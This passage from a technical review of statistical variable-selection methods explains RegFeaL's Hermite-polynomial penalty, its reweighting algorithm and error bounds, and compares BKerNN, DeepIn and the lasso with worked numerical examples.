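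Ledent and Liu's functions are additive, so a reader can inspect them curve by curve, but they cannot represent interactions between inputs. In Luo and Halabi's simulation, for example, each of the four real inputs has some effect of its own, so the best sum of separate curves would use all four, and the list of inputs could be exactly right. That sum would still explain only about 54 per cent of the variance of f, since it cannot represent x₁x₂ and captures only part of exp(x₃ + x₄), which is a product of a function of x₃ and a function of x₄. The bound also concerns prediction and does not guarantee that the selected inputs are the real ones.

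Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity*, returned to the group lasso for data with several outcomes, such as a disease status and the level of a protein. The networks for the different outcomes share their first layer, so setting an input's weights in that layer to zero removes the input from all of them. To make outcomes measured on different scales comparable, the method fits only how each outcome ranks pairs of patients.

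Their error bound depends mainly on the number of real inputs, as long as the total number of inputs grows slowly enough with the number of data points, n. For four real inputs and a function with two derivatives, the excess error falls roughly as n^(−1/6), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 64 times as much data. This rate holds if the total number of inputs grows more slowly than the cube root of n. If the total grows faster, the rate is worse, and the result does not cover totals that grow as fast as n or faster. Feng and Simon's bound depends only logarithmically on the total number of inputs, so it allows many more of them.

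Li and colleagues also prove selection consistency. Since different weights can give the same function, they compare the fitted weights with the whole set of equally good solutions instead of a single true one. They penalise only the first layer, so the rescaling loophole matters here too. Their units use a smooth relative of the ReLU, for which rescaling changes the function slightly, and their training algorithm, AdamW, normally shrinks all weights a little at each step. Both make the loophole harder to exploit, but neither is part of the penalty, and the theorem on prediction requires the separate assumption that the first-layer weights stay bounded.

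## A concave penalty on Hermite polynomial coefficients, 2023

The rescaling loophole in neural networks exists because many different sets of weights give the same function. A basis of orthogonal polynomials avoids this loophole because each function has exactly one set of coefficients. In 2023 Follain and Bach built a method on such a basis and named it RegFeaL, for regularised feature learning. Its main purpose is to find useful combinations of inputs. *Betting on Sparsity* (Follain, 2024), a doctoral thesis on RegFeaL and two related methods, describes variable selection as a by-product, but the variable-selection version is a complete method that allows interactions of any order and uses a concave penalty.

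### Hermite polynomials

There is one Hermite polynomial for each degree. Scaled as Follain and Bach use them, the first four are

h₀(x) = 1

h₁(x) = x

h₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2

h₃(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6

If x follows the standard normal distribution, the average of hₖ(x)² is 1 for every k, and the average of the product of two different Hermite polynomials is 0. For example, h₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2. Since x² has an average of 1, subtracting 1 makes the average of its product with the constant polynomial 0. Dividing by √2 makes the average of h₂(x)² equal to 1.

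Their derivatives are also simple. The derivative of hₖ is √k × hₖ₋₁, so the slope of h₂ is √2 × x.

For d inputs, the basis functions are products with one factor for each input. A list of degrees α = (α₁, …, α_d) identifies each product H_α. With three inputs, for example, α = (1, 0, 2) stands for h₁(x₁) × h₀(x₂) × h₂(x₃), which does not contain x₂ because h₀ is 1. The sum of the degrees, |α|, is 3 here. Writing f̂(α) for the coefficient on H_α, the function is

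f(x) = Σ f̂(α) H_α(x)

where the sum runs over all lists α. These products are again orthonormal if the inputs are independent and standard normal. Follain and Bach use the normal distribution only to define the basis, and the data can have any distribution.

### Overlapping groups

A function f ignores xⱼ exactly when f̂(α) = 0 for every α with αⱼ > 0. The "if" direction is immediate because every remaining term then has the factor h₀(xⱼ) = 1, so xⱼ does not appear in the expansion.

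For the other direction, suppose that f ignores xⱼ and take any α with αⱼ > 0. Because the basis is orthonormal, f̂(α) equals the average of f(x) × H_α(x) over independent standard normal inputs. The only factor of this product that involves xⱼ is the Hermite polynomial of degree αⱼ in xⱼ. Since the inputs are independent, the average of the product is the average of that factor times the average of the rest. That factor averages zero because it is orthogonal to h₀ = 1, so f̂(α) is zero. Follain and Bach's own proof splits f into the terms with xⱼ and the terms without it. The terms with xⱼ cannot cancel one another because they are orthogonal.

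As in the degree-2 polynomial, the groups of coefficients for different inputs overlap. *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (Jenatton, Audibert and Bach, 2009) studied how the choice of overlapping groups determines which sets of coefficients can stay nonzero. The groups used here are suited to removing inputs, because setting the groups for some inputs to zero leaves exactly the terms built from the other inputs. Each subset of inputs therefore corresponds to one possible set of nonzero coefficients.

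### The penalty

Follain and Bach measure how much f depends on input j by

uⱼ = Σ αⱼ f̂(α)² / c_|α|

where c₁, c₂, … are non-negative settings, one for each total degree. If they all equal 1, uⱼ is the average squared derivative of f with respect to xⱼ over independent standard normal inputs. This follows from the derivative rule. Differentiating H_α with respect to xⱼ multiplies it by √αⱼ and lowers the degree in xⱼ by one. Different terms remain different after this step, so they are still orthogonal, and the average square of their sum is the sum of αⱼ f̂(α)².

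The penalty combines these numbers with an exponent r:

Ω(f) = (Σ uⱼ^(r/2))^(1/r)

The method minimises the average squared error plus λ × Ω(f)^r, where Ω(f)^r = Σ uⱼ^(r/2). At r = 1 this is the sum of the square roots √uⱼ, a group lasso with overlapping groups. When r is below 1, the penalty is concave in each √uⱼ, which Follain and Bach chose to reduce shrinkage bias. They used r = 0.33 in all their experiments, although their theorem on prediction covers only r = 1.

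The Hermite penalty resembles the derivative penalty of 2013, but it averages over a bell curve instead of the data points. It therefore also works for yes-or-no inputs coded as 0 and 1, where the derivative penalty is zero for any curve that is flat at both values, such as the cubic 3x² − 2x³. With every c equal to 1, the Hermite penalty at r = 1 is 12 for this cubic and 1 for the straight line x, which fits the same data equally well.

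The new basis also removes an objection to the Gaussian kernel, whose space contains no function of one input alone. In the new basis, f(x) = x₁ is a basis function with a finite penalty.

Because uⱼ averages over a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it can describe the slope badly where the data actually are. If x₂ averages 10 in the data, the slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is around 10, but the penalty treats its size as around 1. Analysts should therefore centre the inputs as well as rescale them. In Follain and Bach's simulations, every input already had mean 0 and variance 1.

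### A strong input and a weak one

Take the function

f = 2h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₁) + 0.5h₁(x₁)h₁(x₂)

which in ordinary notation is 2x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/√2 + 0.5x₁x₂, and let every c equal 1. The three terms have α = (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), so

u₁ = 1 × 2² + 2 × 1² + 1 × 0.5² = 6.25

u₂ = 1 × 0.5² = 0.25

The derivatives confirm this. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2 + √2 × x₁ + 0.5x₂, whose average square is 4 + 2 + 0.25. The slope with respect to x₂ is 0.5x₁, whose average square is 0.25.

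At r = 1, the penalty is √6.25 + √0.25 = 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the weak input x₂ contributes 17 per cent of it. At r = 1/3, the two terms of Σ uⱼ^(r/2) are the cube roots of 2.5 and 0.5, about 1.36 and 0.79. The share of x₂ rises to 37 per cent. As r approaches 0, both shares approach one half and the sum approaches 2, the number of inputs used.

So a lower r strengthens the incentive to drop x₂. Dropping it removes the term x₁x₂, which also lowers u₁ from 6.25 to 6. The sum Σ uⱼ^(r/2) falls by 18 per cent at r = 1 and by 37 per cent at r = 1/3, while the loss of fit is the same in both cases, about 5 per cent of the variance of f. A lower r also makes the penalty relatively more sensitive to small changes in √u₂. At r = 1 it is equally sensitive to √u₁ and √u₂, but at r = 1/3 it is nearly three times as sensitive to √u₂. The stronger incentive to drop x₂ is helpful if the dependence on x₂ is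 only noise and harmful if, as here, it is real.

Because of the overlap, an interaction adds more to the penalty when it brings in new inputs than when other terms already use its inputs. On its own, 0.5h₁(x₁)h₁(x₂) has a penalty of 1 at r = 1, because it contributes 0.5 through each input. If other terms had already brought both √u₁ and √u₂ to 2, adding the same interaction would raise the penalty by 0.12.

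### Controlling the degree

The settings c control smoothness. An average squared derivative alone does not restrict a polynomial enough, which is also why Rosasco and colleagues needed a norm penalty. Follain and Bach instead divide each squared coefficient by c_|α|, so a small c_|α| penalizes terms of total degree |α| heavily, and a value of zero excludes them.

The paper considers two choices of cₖ. One sets cₖ to 1 up to a maximum degree M and to 0 beyond it. The other sets cₖ = ρᵏ, with ρ below 1, which allows every degree but penalizes higher degrees more heavily. With ρ = 0.5, the penalty doubles the squared coefficients of degree 1, quadruples those of degree 2 and multiplies those of degree 3 by eight. In the example, u₁ becomes 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 and u₂ becomes 1. The curved term h₂(x₁) now adds as much to u₁ as the linear term does, although its coefficient is half as large.

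With a maximum degree of 1, the function is linear and each input has a single coefficient, whose absolute value is √uⱼ. At r = 1 the penalty is the lasso penalty. An exponent r below 1 gives linear regression with a power penalty.

Follain and Bach's method effectively has an extra setting too, although they had objected to the norm penalty for having one. In their experiments they fixed r but chose both λ and ρ by cross-validation, and ρ serves much the same purpose as the strength of the norm penalty. When they compared their method with others, they tried seven values each of λ and ρ, or 49 combinations.

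### Fitting by reweighting

With separate groups, the group lasso can threshold one group at a time. Here, changing the coefficient on x₁x₂ changes both u₁ and u₂, so no such formula is available. Follain and Bach therefore replace the penalty with a weighted sum,

u₁/η₁ + u₂/η₂ + … + u_d/η_d

where η₁ to η_d are positive importance weights whose powers ηⱼ^(r/(2 − r)) add up to 1. For fixed weights, this is a sum of squared coefficients, so fitting f is ridge regression. For a fixed f, a formula gives the best weights:

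ηⱼ = (uⱼ^(r/2) / Σ uₖ^(r/2))^((2 − r)/r)

where the sum runs over all inputs k. The fraction in brackets is the input's share of the penalty, as computed in the example. At r = 1 the outer exponent is 1 and the weights are the shares themselves, so η is (0.83, 0.17). At r = 1/3, each weight is the fifth power of the share.

With these weights, the sum takes its smallest possible value, which is Ω(f)² for every r. In the example at r = 1,

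6.25/0.83 + 0.25/0.17 = 7.5 + 1.5 = 9

using the unrounded weights 5/6 and 1/6. This is the square of the penalty of 3. Equal weights of 0.5 would give 13. In both the preprint and the journal version of 2024, Follain and Bach print this minimum as Ω(f)^r, which would be 3 here. Their formula for the weights is correct, and substituting it into the sum gives the square.

The error has little practical effect. The algorithm minimises the squared error plus λΩ² instead of λΩ^r, but for any solution that uses at least one input, this amounts to a different value of λ, which cross-validation chooses. But with a single input, Ω² is an ordinary ridge penalty, so the squared version cannot remove the last useful input, no matter how large λ is.

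The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every input the same weight, so that each has a share of 1/d.
2. With the weights fixed, fit f by ridge regression, in which the penalty on f̂(α)² is (τ + λ Σ αⱼ/ηⱼ)/c_|α|.
3. Compute each uⱼ from the fitted coefficients, and from these the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually fewer than ten times.

The ridge strength τ in step 2 is tiny and fixed in advance. It keeps the equations numerically stable and plays no part in the selection.

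Step 2 is also a kernel ridge regression, with the kernel

k(x, x′) = Σ c_|α| H_α(x) H_α(x′) / (τ + λ Σ αⱼ/ηⱼ)

If ηⱼ is small, every term containing xⱼ has a large denominator and contributes little to the similarity, so two data points that differ only in xⱼ are treated as almost identical. Ordinary kernel ridge regression uses a fixed kernel, whereas RegFeaL adapts its kernel to the inputs that have proved useful.

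### The weights at work

To see how the rounds proceed in the example, suppose that f is the true function, the two inputs are independent and standard normal, every c is 1, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error. Ridge regression then divides each true coefficient by 1 + λ Σ αⱼ/ηⱼ. Let λ be 0.1 for r = 1 and 0.00625 for r = 1/3, which makes the first round the same for both exponents. Follain and Bach scale their candidate values of λ similarly.

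| Round | r = 1: coefficient on x₁ | r = 1: coefficient on x₁x₂ | r = 1/3: coefficient on x₁ | r = 1/3: coefficient on x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 1.67 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 1.80 | 0.24 | 1.99 | 0 |
| True value | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

At r = 1, the method keeps both inputs but shrinks both coefficients. The coefficient on x₁ is 10 per cent too small, and that on x₁x₂ is less than half its true value. At r = 1/3, each fall in the importance of x₂ raises the penalty on its term in the next round, which lowers its importance further until it reaches zero. The coefficient on x₁, the strong input, ends within 1 per cent of its true value.

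Here the concave penalty has removed a real input. Halving λ to 0.003125 prevents this, and the coefficient on x₁x₂ then settles at about 0.26. The analyst has to find such a λ by cross-validation, which may fail with noisy data because x₂ contributes so little to the predictions.

### Local minima

With squared error and r = 1, the problem is convex and has a single solution. Follain and Bach acknowledge that when r is below 1, the algorithm can reach only a local minimum. The example has two local minima at r = 1/3 and λ = 0.003125. If the algorithm starts from equal weights, it keeps x₂. If x₂ starts with a 10 per cent share, its coefficient falls to zero. The second solution is worse, with a penalised error of about 0.27 compared with 0.25 for the first, but the algorithm cannot leave it.

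Once an input's weight reaches zero, the input can never return, because the penalty on each of its terms is then infinite. With an exponent below 1, the algorithm can therefore stop at almost any subset of the inputs. Starting with equal weights is a sensible precaution, since it favours no input and lets products such as x₁x₂ enter from the first round, but it does not guarantee the best subset.

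### Sampling the terms

The kernel has too many terms to compute in full. With 40 inputs and a maximum degree of 5, it has more than 1.2 million, and with cₖ = ρᵏ it has infinitely many. Follain and Bach draw m of them at random in each round and weight them so that their sum equals the full kernel on average.

To make all terms up to a maximum degree M equally likely, the method draws d different whole numbers between 1 and M + d at random and sorts them. The number of integers skipped just before each drawn number is the degree of the corresponding input. With three inputs and M = 4, the numbers 2, 3 and 6 skip one integer, then none, then two, which gives α = (1, 0, 2). If all the degrees are zero, the term is the constant, and the method draws again.

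For cₖ = ρᵏ, the method first draws a total degree from a table of probabilities that takes the penalty into account, then picks a term of that degree at random. This works only while all the weights are equal, so in later rounds the method sorts the inputs by weight and splits them at the largest gap into an important and an unimportant group. It draws a separate total degree for each group, and the penalty makes a high total for the unimportant group unlikely. Most of the terms drawn therefore involve only important inputs, where a detailed description of the function is useful.

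If there are more data points than sampled terms, the method solves for the m coefficients directly. Otherwise it uses the kernel form, with one unknown for each data point. A value of m that is too small worsens the fit, but beyond a certain point increasing m only adds computing time.

Sampling gives each round a different random approximation of the kernel, so the fit to the training data can get worse from one round to the next. With the full kernel, the penalised error could not increase between rounds. Any term not sampled has a coefficient of zero in that round, so an input can drop out by chance if none of the sampled terms contains it. This is unlikely at the start, because with 40 inputs and a maximum degree of 5, one term in nine contains any given input, and a sample of 2,500 terms would include it about 280 times. Dropping out by chance becomes more likely once the input's weight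 is small. *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* (Follain and Bach, 2025) later replaced the polynomials with smooth functions of one-dimensional projections of the data.

### From small weights to excluded inputs

Every round is a ridge regression, which does not produce exact zeros. In the table, the coefficient on x₁x₂ is still 0.02 after ten rounds, although its limit is zero. Apart from accidents of sampling, the fitted function therefore depends at least slightly on every input. After fitting, Follain and Bach keep only the inputs whose weights exceed a threshold.

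In the paper's comparison with other methods, an input was kept if its share was at least 1/d, its starting value. Since the shares of the d inputs add up to 1, this rule keeps the inputs with at least an average share. It always keeps at least one input, but it can be too strict when most inputs matter. In the example with two inputs, the threshold is 50 per cent, so x₂ would be dropped even at its true share of 17 or 37 per cent. If the same function were defined on ten inputs, the threshold would be 10 per cent and x₂ would be kept.

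The effect of this threshold depends on the exponent r. Suppose again that only two of ten inputs affect f. At r = 1, the rule drops the weaker one if its √u is less than a ninth of the other's. At r = 1/3, shares depend on the cube roots of √u, so the rule drops the weaker input only if its √u is less than 1/729 of the other's. With a low exponent, the fitting therefore does most of the selection, and the threshold removes only inputs whose effect the fitting has reduced almost to nothing.

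This makes it risky to stop early. In the table for r = 1/3, the share of x₂ is falling towards zero but is still 26 per cent after five rounds and 17 per cent after ten. The 50 per cent threshold for two inputs still removes x₂, but the threshold is much lower with many inputs, and an input whose weight falls this slowly could stay above it. Follain and Bach used five rounds in that comparison.

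The analyst has to refit on the selected inputs to get a function that ignores the others exactly. Follain and Bach did this with multivariate adaptive regression splines, a 1991 method that builds a function from products of simple bent lines. The refit also removes the shrinkage that the concave penalty leaves. The resulting function replaces the Hermite expansion that was used to select the inputs. In their other two experiments, they skipped the refit and predicted directly from the Hermite expansion.

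## From selecting inputs to learning directions, 2023 to 2026

The version of RegFeaL that selects inputs is a special case of a broader version, which looks for a few weighted sums of the inputs that determine the prediction. Follain and Bach proved one theorem that covers both versions and tested both on simulated data. In theory, later methods from 2024 and 2026 need far less data when there are many inputs.

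### An error bound that grows with the number of inputs

The theorem bounds the excess risk of the fitted function compared with f*, the best function in the Hermite space. If the vector of inputs is never longer than R and cₖ = ρᵏ, the excess risk is, with high probability, at most a constant times

Ω(f*) × √(1 + e^(R²/2)/(1 − ρ)^d) / √n

Because of the factor 1/√n, halving the bound takes four times as much data. Ω(f*) depends only on the relevant inputs, so adding irrelevant ones does not raise it, but the root grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. At ρ = 0.5, the factor (1 − ρ)^(−d/2) is 32 for ten inputs and about a million for forty, so keeping the same bound with forty inputs takes about a billion times as much data as with ten.

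A smaller ρ lowers this factor but raises Ω(f*), because it penalizes high-degree terms more heavily. The table shows the trade-off for sin(2x₁) + sin(2x₂), a function from Follain and Bach's experiments.

| ρ | (1 − ρ)^(−d/2) for d = 10 | (1 − ρ)^(−d/2) for d = 40 | Ω(f*) at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,125 | 10¹⁴ | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1.0 million | 30 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 87 | 19,000 |

The bound grows with the product of the factor and Ω(f*). For forty inputs this product is at least 650,000 for any ρ. The term e^(R²/2) makes the bound larger still. If every input has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length of the input vector is d, so R² is at least d and this term grows exponentially too. Follain and Bach expect that a finer analysis could improve it, but acknowledge that their method does not overcome the curse of dimensionality, the steep growth in the data needed as inputs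 are added.

The theorem assumes r = 1 and the full kernel, unlike the experiments. It also concerns only prediction, and a function that depends slightly on several irrelevant inputs can predict almost as well as f*. Follain and Bach did not study whether RegFeaL finds the right inputs or directions, because such results usually need much stronger assumptions, for example that f* is steep enough along each relevant direction.

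### Two relevant inputs among forty

RegFeaL did much better in simulations than this bound suggests. Follain and Bach drew 10 or 40 independent inputs from a uniform distribution with variance 1. The outcome was sin(2x₁) + sin(2x₂) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a perfect model would explain about 79 per cent of the outcome's variation. They varied the number of data points and generated five data sets for each setting.

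They compared RegFeaL with kernel ridge regression on the same Hermite terms and with MAVE (minimum average variance estimation), an established method that estimates the important directions from local fits. RegFeaL predicted well with both 10 and 40 inputs and did not need a large sample. Kernel ridge regression failed with 40 inputs because its kernel could not adapt to a function of only two of them. MAVE needed more data than RegFeaL, especially with 40 inputs.

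Neither competing method selects inputs. MAVE searches among all directions, which is harder than selecting inputs when the relevant directions are two of the inputs. A sparse additive model would have been a stronger alternative to compare against, since the outcome is a sum of two separate curves. For the same reason, the experiment does not test RegFeaL's main advantage over additive models, its ability to represent interactions. Follain and Bach used a function that contains a product only in the experiments on learning directions.

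### One direction, two inputs

A multi-index model is a function of a few weighted sums of the inputs:

f(x) = g(z₁, …, z_s)

Each z is a weighted sum of x₁ to x_d, and its vector of weights is called a direction. Selecting inputs is the special case in which each z is a single input.

To count directions, Follain and Bach use a matrix M_f with d rows and d columns. If every c equals 1, the entry in row j and column k is the average of

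∂f/∂xⱼ × ∂f/∂xₖ

over independent standard normal inputs. The diagonal entries are therefore the numbers uⱼ from the penalty on inputs. The eigenvalues of M_f measure how strongly f varies along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of directions that f uses. The penalty on directions has the same form as the penalty on inputs, with these eigenvalues in place of the numbers uⱼ.

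The function f = g(x₁ + x₂) uses two inputs but only one direction. Its two partial derivatives are both g′(x₁ + x₂), so all four entries of M_f are the same number m, and the eigenvalues are 2m and 0. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction in which x₁ rises and x₂ falls by the same amount, which leaves f unchanged. If g(t) = t, then m = 1, and at r = 1 the penalty on inputs is 2 while the penalty on directions is √2, or about 1.41.

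Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and f uses only the first. The penalty on inputs falls from 2 to 1.41. The penalty on directions stays the same, because a rotation does not change the eigenvalues. This invariance requires the settings c to depend only on a term's total degree, since a rotation mixes Hermite terms of the same total degree but never terms of different degrees. In each round, the algorithm rotates the data to line up with the eigenvectors of M_f and then reweights the rotated coordinates as it would reweight inputs.

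A function of one direction can be plotted on a single graph, but the graph's horizontal axis is a weighted sum of inputs. If that sum includes forty inputs, the function depends on all forty, so anyone computing a prediction has to measure them all.

With two or more directions, the fitted directions may also differ from the ones that make the function simplest. For sin(2z₁) + sin(2z₂), with every c equal to 1, the eigenvalues of M_f are about 2.07 and 1.93, and the eigenvectors point along z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. In these coordinates, the same function is

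2 × sin(z₁ + z₂) × cos(z₁ − z₂)

RegFeaL would have found exactly the right plane, but a reader would see a product of two curves instead of a simple sum.

### Finding two directions in ten or forty dimensions

Follain and Bach repeated the sine experiment with the two relevant directions at random angles to the inputs. With 10 inputs, RegFeaL and MAVE performed similarly. Given enough data, both found the directions and predicted as well as the noise allowed. With 40 inputs, MAVE performed poorly when data were scarce, and RegFeaL needed a much larger sample to find the directions accurately.

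Follain and Bach attribute this to the polynomial basis. For a normally distributed input x, about 70 per cent of the variance of sin(2x) comes from the Hermite terms of degrees 3 and 5. If x is one of the inputs, these are two terms. If x is a weighted sum of forty inputs, the degree-5 part alone is spread over about 1.1 million terms until the algorithm finds the right rotation.

The function with a product was the polynomial

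z₁ + z₂ − z₁² − z₂² + 2z₁z₂³ − 4

Here the two methods found the directions about equally well. With 40 inputs, RegFeaL predicted better, because MAVE consistently kept too few directions when it had not learned them precisely. In a separate run with 10 inputs and 5,000 noiseless data points from the sine function, exactly two directions had importance shares that rose above their starting value of one tenth, so RegFeaL also found the right number of directions.

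### The claim about correlated inputs

All these simulations used independent inputs. Follain and Bach still describe RegFeaL as robust to correlation, reasoning that rotating the data does not affect the version that learns directions and that reversing the sign of an input affects neither version.

For learning directions, this argument is only partly right. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. RegFeaL therefore treats the correlated data like uncorrelated data with very unequal spreads. The experiments did not cover that case either, and such data contain little information about the slope along the coordinate with variance 0.1.

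The argument does not support using the method to select inputs, because reversing a sign turns a correlation of 0.9 into −0.9, not 0. The theorem on prediction allows correlated inputs, but it does not cover which inputs the method keeps.

### Learned curves along learned directions

In 2024 Follain and Bach introduced BKerNN (Brownian kernel neural network), which they revised in 2025. It replaces the polynomials with an average of m curves:

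f(x) = c + (g₁(w₁·x) + … + g_m(w_m·x))/m

Here w·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by w. The model is a neural network with one hidden layer, except that each unit has its own learned curve g instead of a fixed function such as the ReLU. A curve's norm is the square root of the integral of its squared slope. For fixed weights, fitting the curves is a kernel ridge regression with an exact solution. The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating the weights with a small gradient step followed by thresholding.

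The design also closes the rescaling loophole of neural networks. If a curve has norm G when its weight vector has length 1, then using a weight vector of length ℓ adds an amount proportional to

½(G²/ℓ + ℓ)

to the basic penalty. This is smallest at ℓ = G. If G = 1, shrinking the weights from there to a tenth of their length raises it from 1 to about 5, so training cannot escape the penalty by making the weights tiny.

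BKerNN has separate penalties for selecting inputs and for learning directions. Let tⱼ be the root mean square of the m weights that belong to input j. The penalty on inputs adds up these numbers, which makes it a group lasso like those on a network's first layer. The penalty on directions adds up the singular values of the weight matrix instead, because the number of nonzero singular values is the number of directions. Both have concave versions, which replace each t with

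log(1 + st)/s

where s sets the amount of concavity. Unlike the slope of RegFeaL's power penalty, the slope of this one is finite at zero, so an input that drops out can return. Thresholding also produces exact zeros, which RegFeaL's ridge steps do not.

The bound on the excess risk of BKerNN falls as

min((d/n)^(1/2), n^(−1/6))

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the input vectors. The first expression is the smaller one as long as d is below n^(2/3), for example up to 100 inputs with 1,000 data points. Going from 10 to 40 inputs then takes four times as much data, compared with a billion times for RegFeaL's bound at ρ = 0.5. The other expression does not depend on d at all, but it falls much more slowly as n grows. Follain and Bach conjecture that the true rate is n^(−1/2) without the factor d.

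These results cover only a basic penalty, the average length of the weight vectors, which targets neither inputs nor directions. Follain and Bach report that it works less well in practice than the other penalties. They say that analyzing concave penalties in this setting is an open problem, and they prove nothing about finding the right inputs or directions.

They tested the concave penalties on 20 simulated data sets, each with 20 inputs and 214 training points. When only five inputs or five directions mattered, the concave penalties predicted better than the convex ones. When all 20 inputs mattered, the penalties performed similarly. The outcomes were sums of terms such as sin(x₁), and the inputs lay between −1 and 1, where a straight line explains 99.8 per cent of the variance of sin(x). The test with five relevant inputs was therefore close to linear regression, where concave penalties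 were already known to have an advantage.

In another simulation, Follain and Bach compared BKerNN with a ReLU network and kernel ridge regression. The outcome was |sin z₁ + sin z₂ + sin z₃|, without noise, where z₁ to z₃ were the input's coordinates along three random perpendicular directions. With 15 inputs, BKerNN needed the fewest data points to predict well. It also found the three directions, which the ReLU network did not do at any sample size. With 212 data points, all three methods became worse as the number of inputs grew, BKerNN the least and kernel ridge regression the most.

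The network's failure to find the directions is less surprising because sin z is again nearly straight over this range. The outcome is therefore close to |z₁ + z₂ + z₃|, which depends on only one direction. The average squared slope along that direction is about fifty times that along either of the two directions perpendicular to it. A network can therefore predict well without learning the other two, which makes BKerNN's success in finding them more impressive.

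Follain and Bach also used 17 real data sets, most of them cut to 400 training and 100 test points. The ReLU network and BKerNN with the concave penalty on directions were most often the best, with similar average scores, and kernel ridge regression was often the worst. The version of BKerNN that selects inputs was not one of the top two. On these data, describing the function in terms of a few inputs seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat, unlike describing it in terms of directions.

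### Selecting inputs and directions together

A function can use few directions and still need every input, or use few inputs and depend on them in many directions. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, penalise both. Their method, DeepIn, fits

f(x) = g(Bx)

where g is a neural network and B is a matrix with d rows and d columns. Each row of B contains the weights of one direction, and each column contains the weights of one input in all the directions. The method applies one group lasso to the rows and another to the columns, and a further penalty shrinks the network g. For g(x₁ + x₂), the matrix needs one nonzero row and two nonzero columns. If B is the identity matrix, the method is an ordinary network, so it can still represent functions that need every input separately.

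For a twice-differentiable function that depends on s directions, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−4/(s + 4)), the same rate as for a function of s inputs. With five directions, reducing the error tenfold takes about 180 times as much data. A function of the sum of forty inputs depends on only one direction, so its error falls at the same rate as for a function of one input. Methods that only select inputs cannot achieve this rate because they must keep all forty.

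Tan and colleagues also prove that the probability of finding the right numbers of inputs and directions tends to one, even if d grows exponentially with a power of n. Since the fitted function converges to the true one, a fit with the right number of inputs should have the right ones. The theorem requires strong enough signals. It also requires any irrelevant rows, columns or weights left in the fitted network to add at least a certain amount to the penalty, which an analyst cannot check without knowing which ones are irrelevant.

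The algorithm also follows the theory less closely than the theorem suggests. Gradient steps do not produce exact zeros here, so Tan and colleagues set rows and columns to zero when their lengths fall below chosen cut-offs. The rescaling loophole affects these lengths. The penalty on the network closes the loophole in the full problem, but Tan and colleagues choose the strength of the row penalty first, with all the other penalties switched off, and the loophole is open at that stage.

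Their main simulation has 200 inputs. The reported selection rates imply that 100 of them are relevant. These relevant inputs act through five directions. For each method, the table gives the average number of relevant and irrelevant inputs kept over 50 repetitions, and the squared prediction error as a share of the outcome's average square.

| Method | Correlation 0: relevant kept | Irrelevant kept | Error | Correlation 0.2: relevant kept | Irrelevant kept | Error |
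|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIn | 96 | 1 | 0.16 | 96 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Luo and Halabi's network | 93 | 38 | 0.28 | 93 | 47 | 0.46 |
| LassoNet | 86 | 21 | 0.36 | 82 | 20 | 0.54 |

In Luo and Halabi's own simulation, their concave penalties selected almost exactly the right four inputs out of a thousand. Here their network kept more than a third of the irrelevant inputs. Different researchers ran the two tests, and they also used different kinds of function. The function here depends on half of the inputs but only through five directions, so it is sparse in directions and not in inputs, which suits DeepIn. The correlations are mild in both columns.

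On real data, the number of inputs that DeepIn kept varied widely:

| Data | Inputs kept | Directions | DeepIn | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on blog posts | 31 of 280 | 11 | error 0.36 | error 0.42 |
| Gene activity and cognitive test scores | 139 of 192 | 138 | error 0.42 | error 0.43 |
| MNIST digits | 457 of 784 | 332 | 97.3% correct | 95.8% correct |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 716 of 784 | 461 | 89.2% correct | 88.7% correct |

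DeepIn's clearest success is on the blog data, where LassoNet kept about as many inputs, 33, but had a higher error, 0.49. For the images, DeepIn predicted better than the ordinary network, but its description consists of hundreds of directions, each a weighted sum of up to several hundred pixels. Tan and colleagues argue that this is because a single pixel in an image carries little information, while lines and shapes carry most of it. That is a good reason to learn directions, even though they do not give the reader a short list.

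The gene data come from only 295 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the small difference in error is well within the variation between repetitions. DeepIn used almost as many directions as genes, so it found no simpler structure in the data. Over ten repetitions, 64 genes appeared in every selection.

Tan and colleagues add a significance test for each selected input, which checks whether its whole column of B could be zero. In simulations, the test detected relevant inputs almost every time, and for most irrelevant inputs it gave a false positive about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. For 14 of the 64 genes, the test found no significant evidence of an effect on the score (p-values above 0.05), even though DeepIn had selected them in every repetition. Three of the 14 had a p-value of 1.0000.

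## Whether the selected inputs are the right ones

A method can consistently select an irrelevant input, as DeepIn's 14 doubtful genes suggest. A selection is false if the outcome does not depend on the input once the other inputs are known. In 2006 statisticians worked out the conditions under which the lasso makes false selections no matter how much data it has. Later procedures limit false selections or test the inputs that a method has kept.

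### Correlations that mislead the lasso

Suppose the outcome is 5x₁ + 5x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. A third input, x₃, is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with both x₁ and x₂. Every input has variance 1, the training error is half the average squared error, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error.

If the lasso selected only x₁ and x₂, it would shrink both coefficients from 5 to 5 − λ. The residual would then contain λx₁ + λx₂, whose covariance with x₃ is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. The lasso leaves a coefficient at zero only if this covariance is at most λ, so x₃ enters the model. A smaller λ would not keep x₃ out, because the covariance shrinks in proportion to λ.

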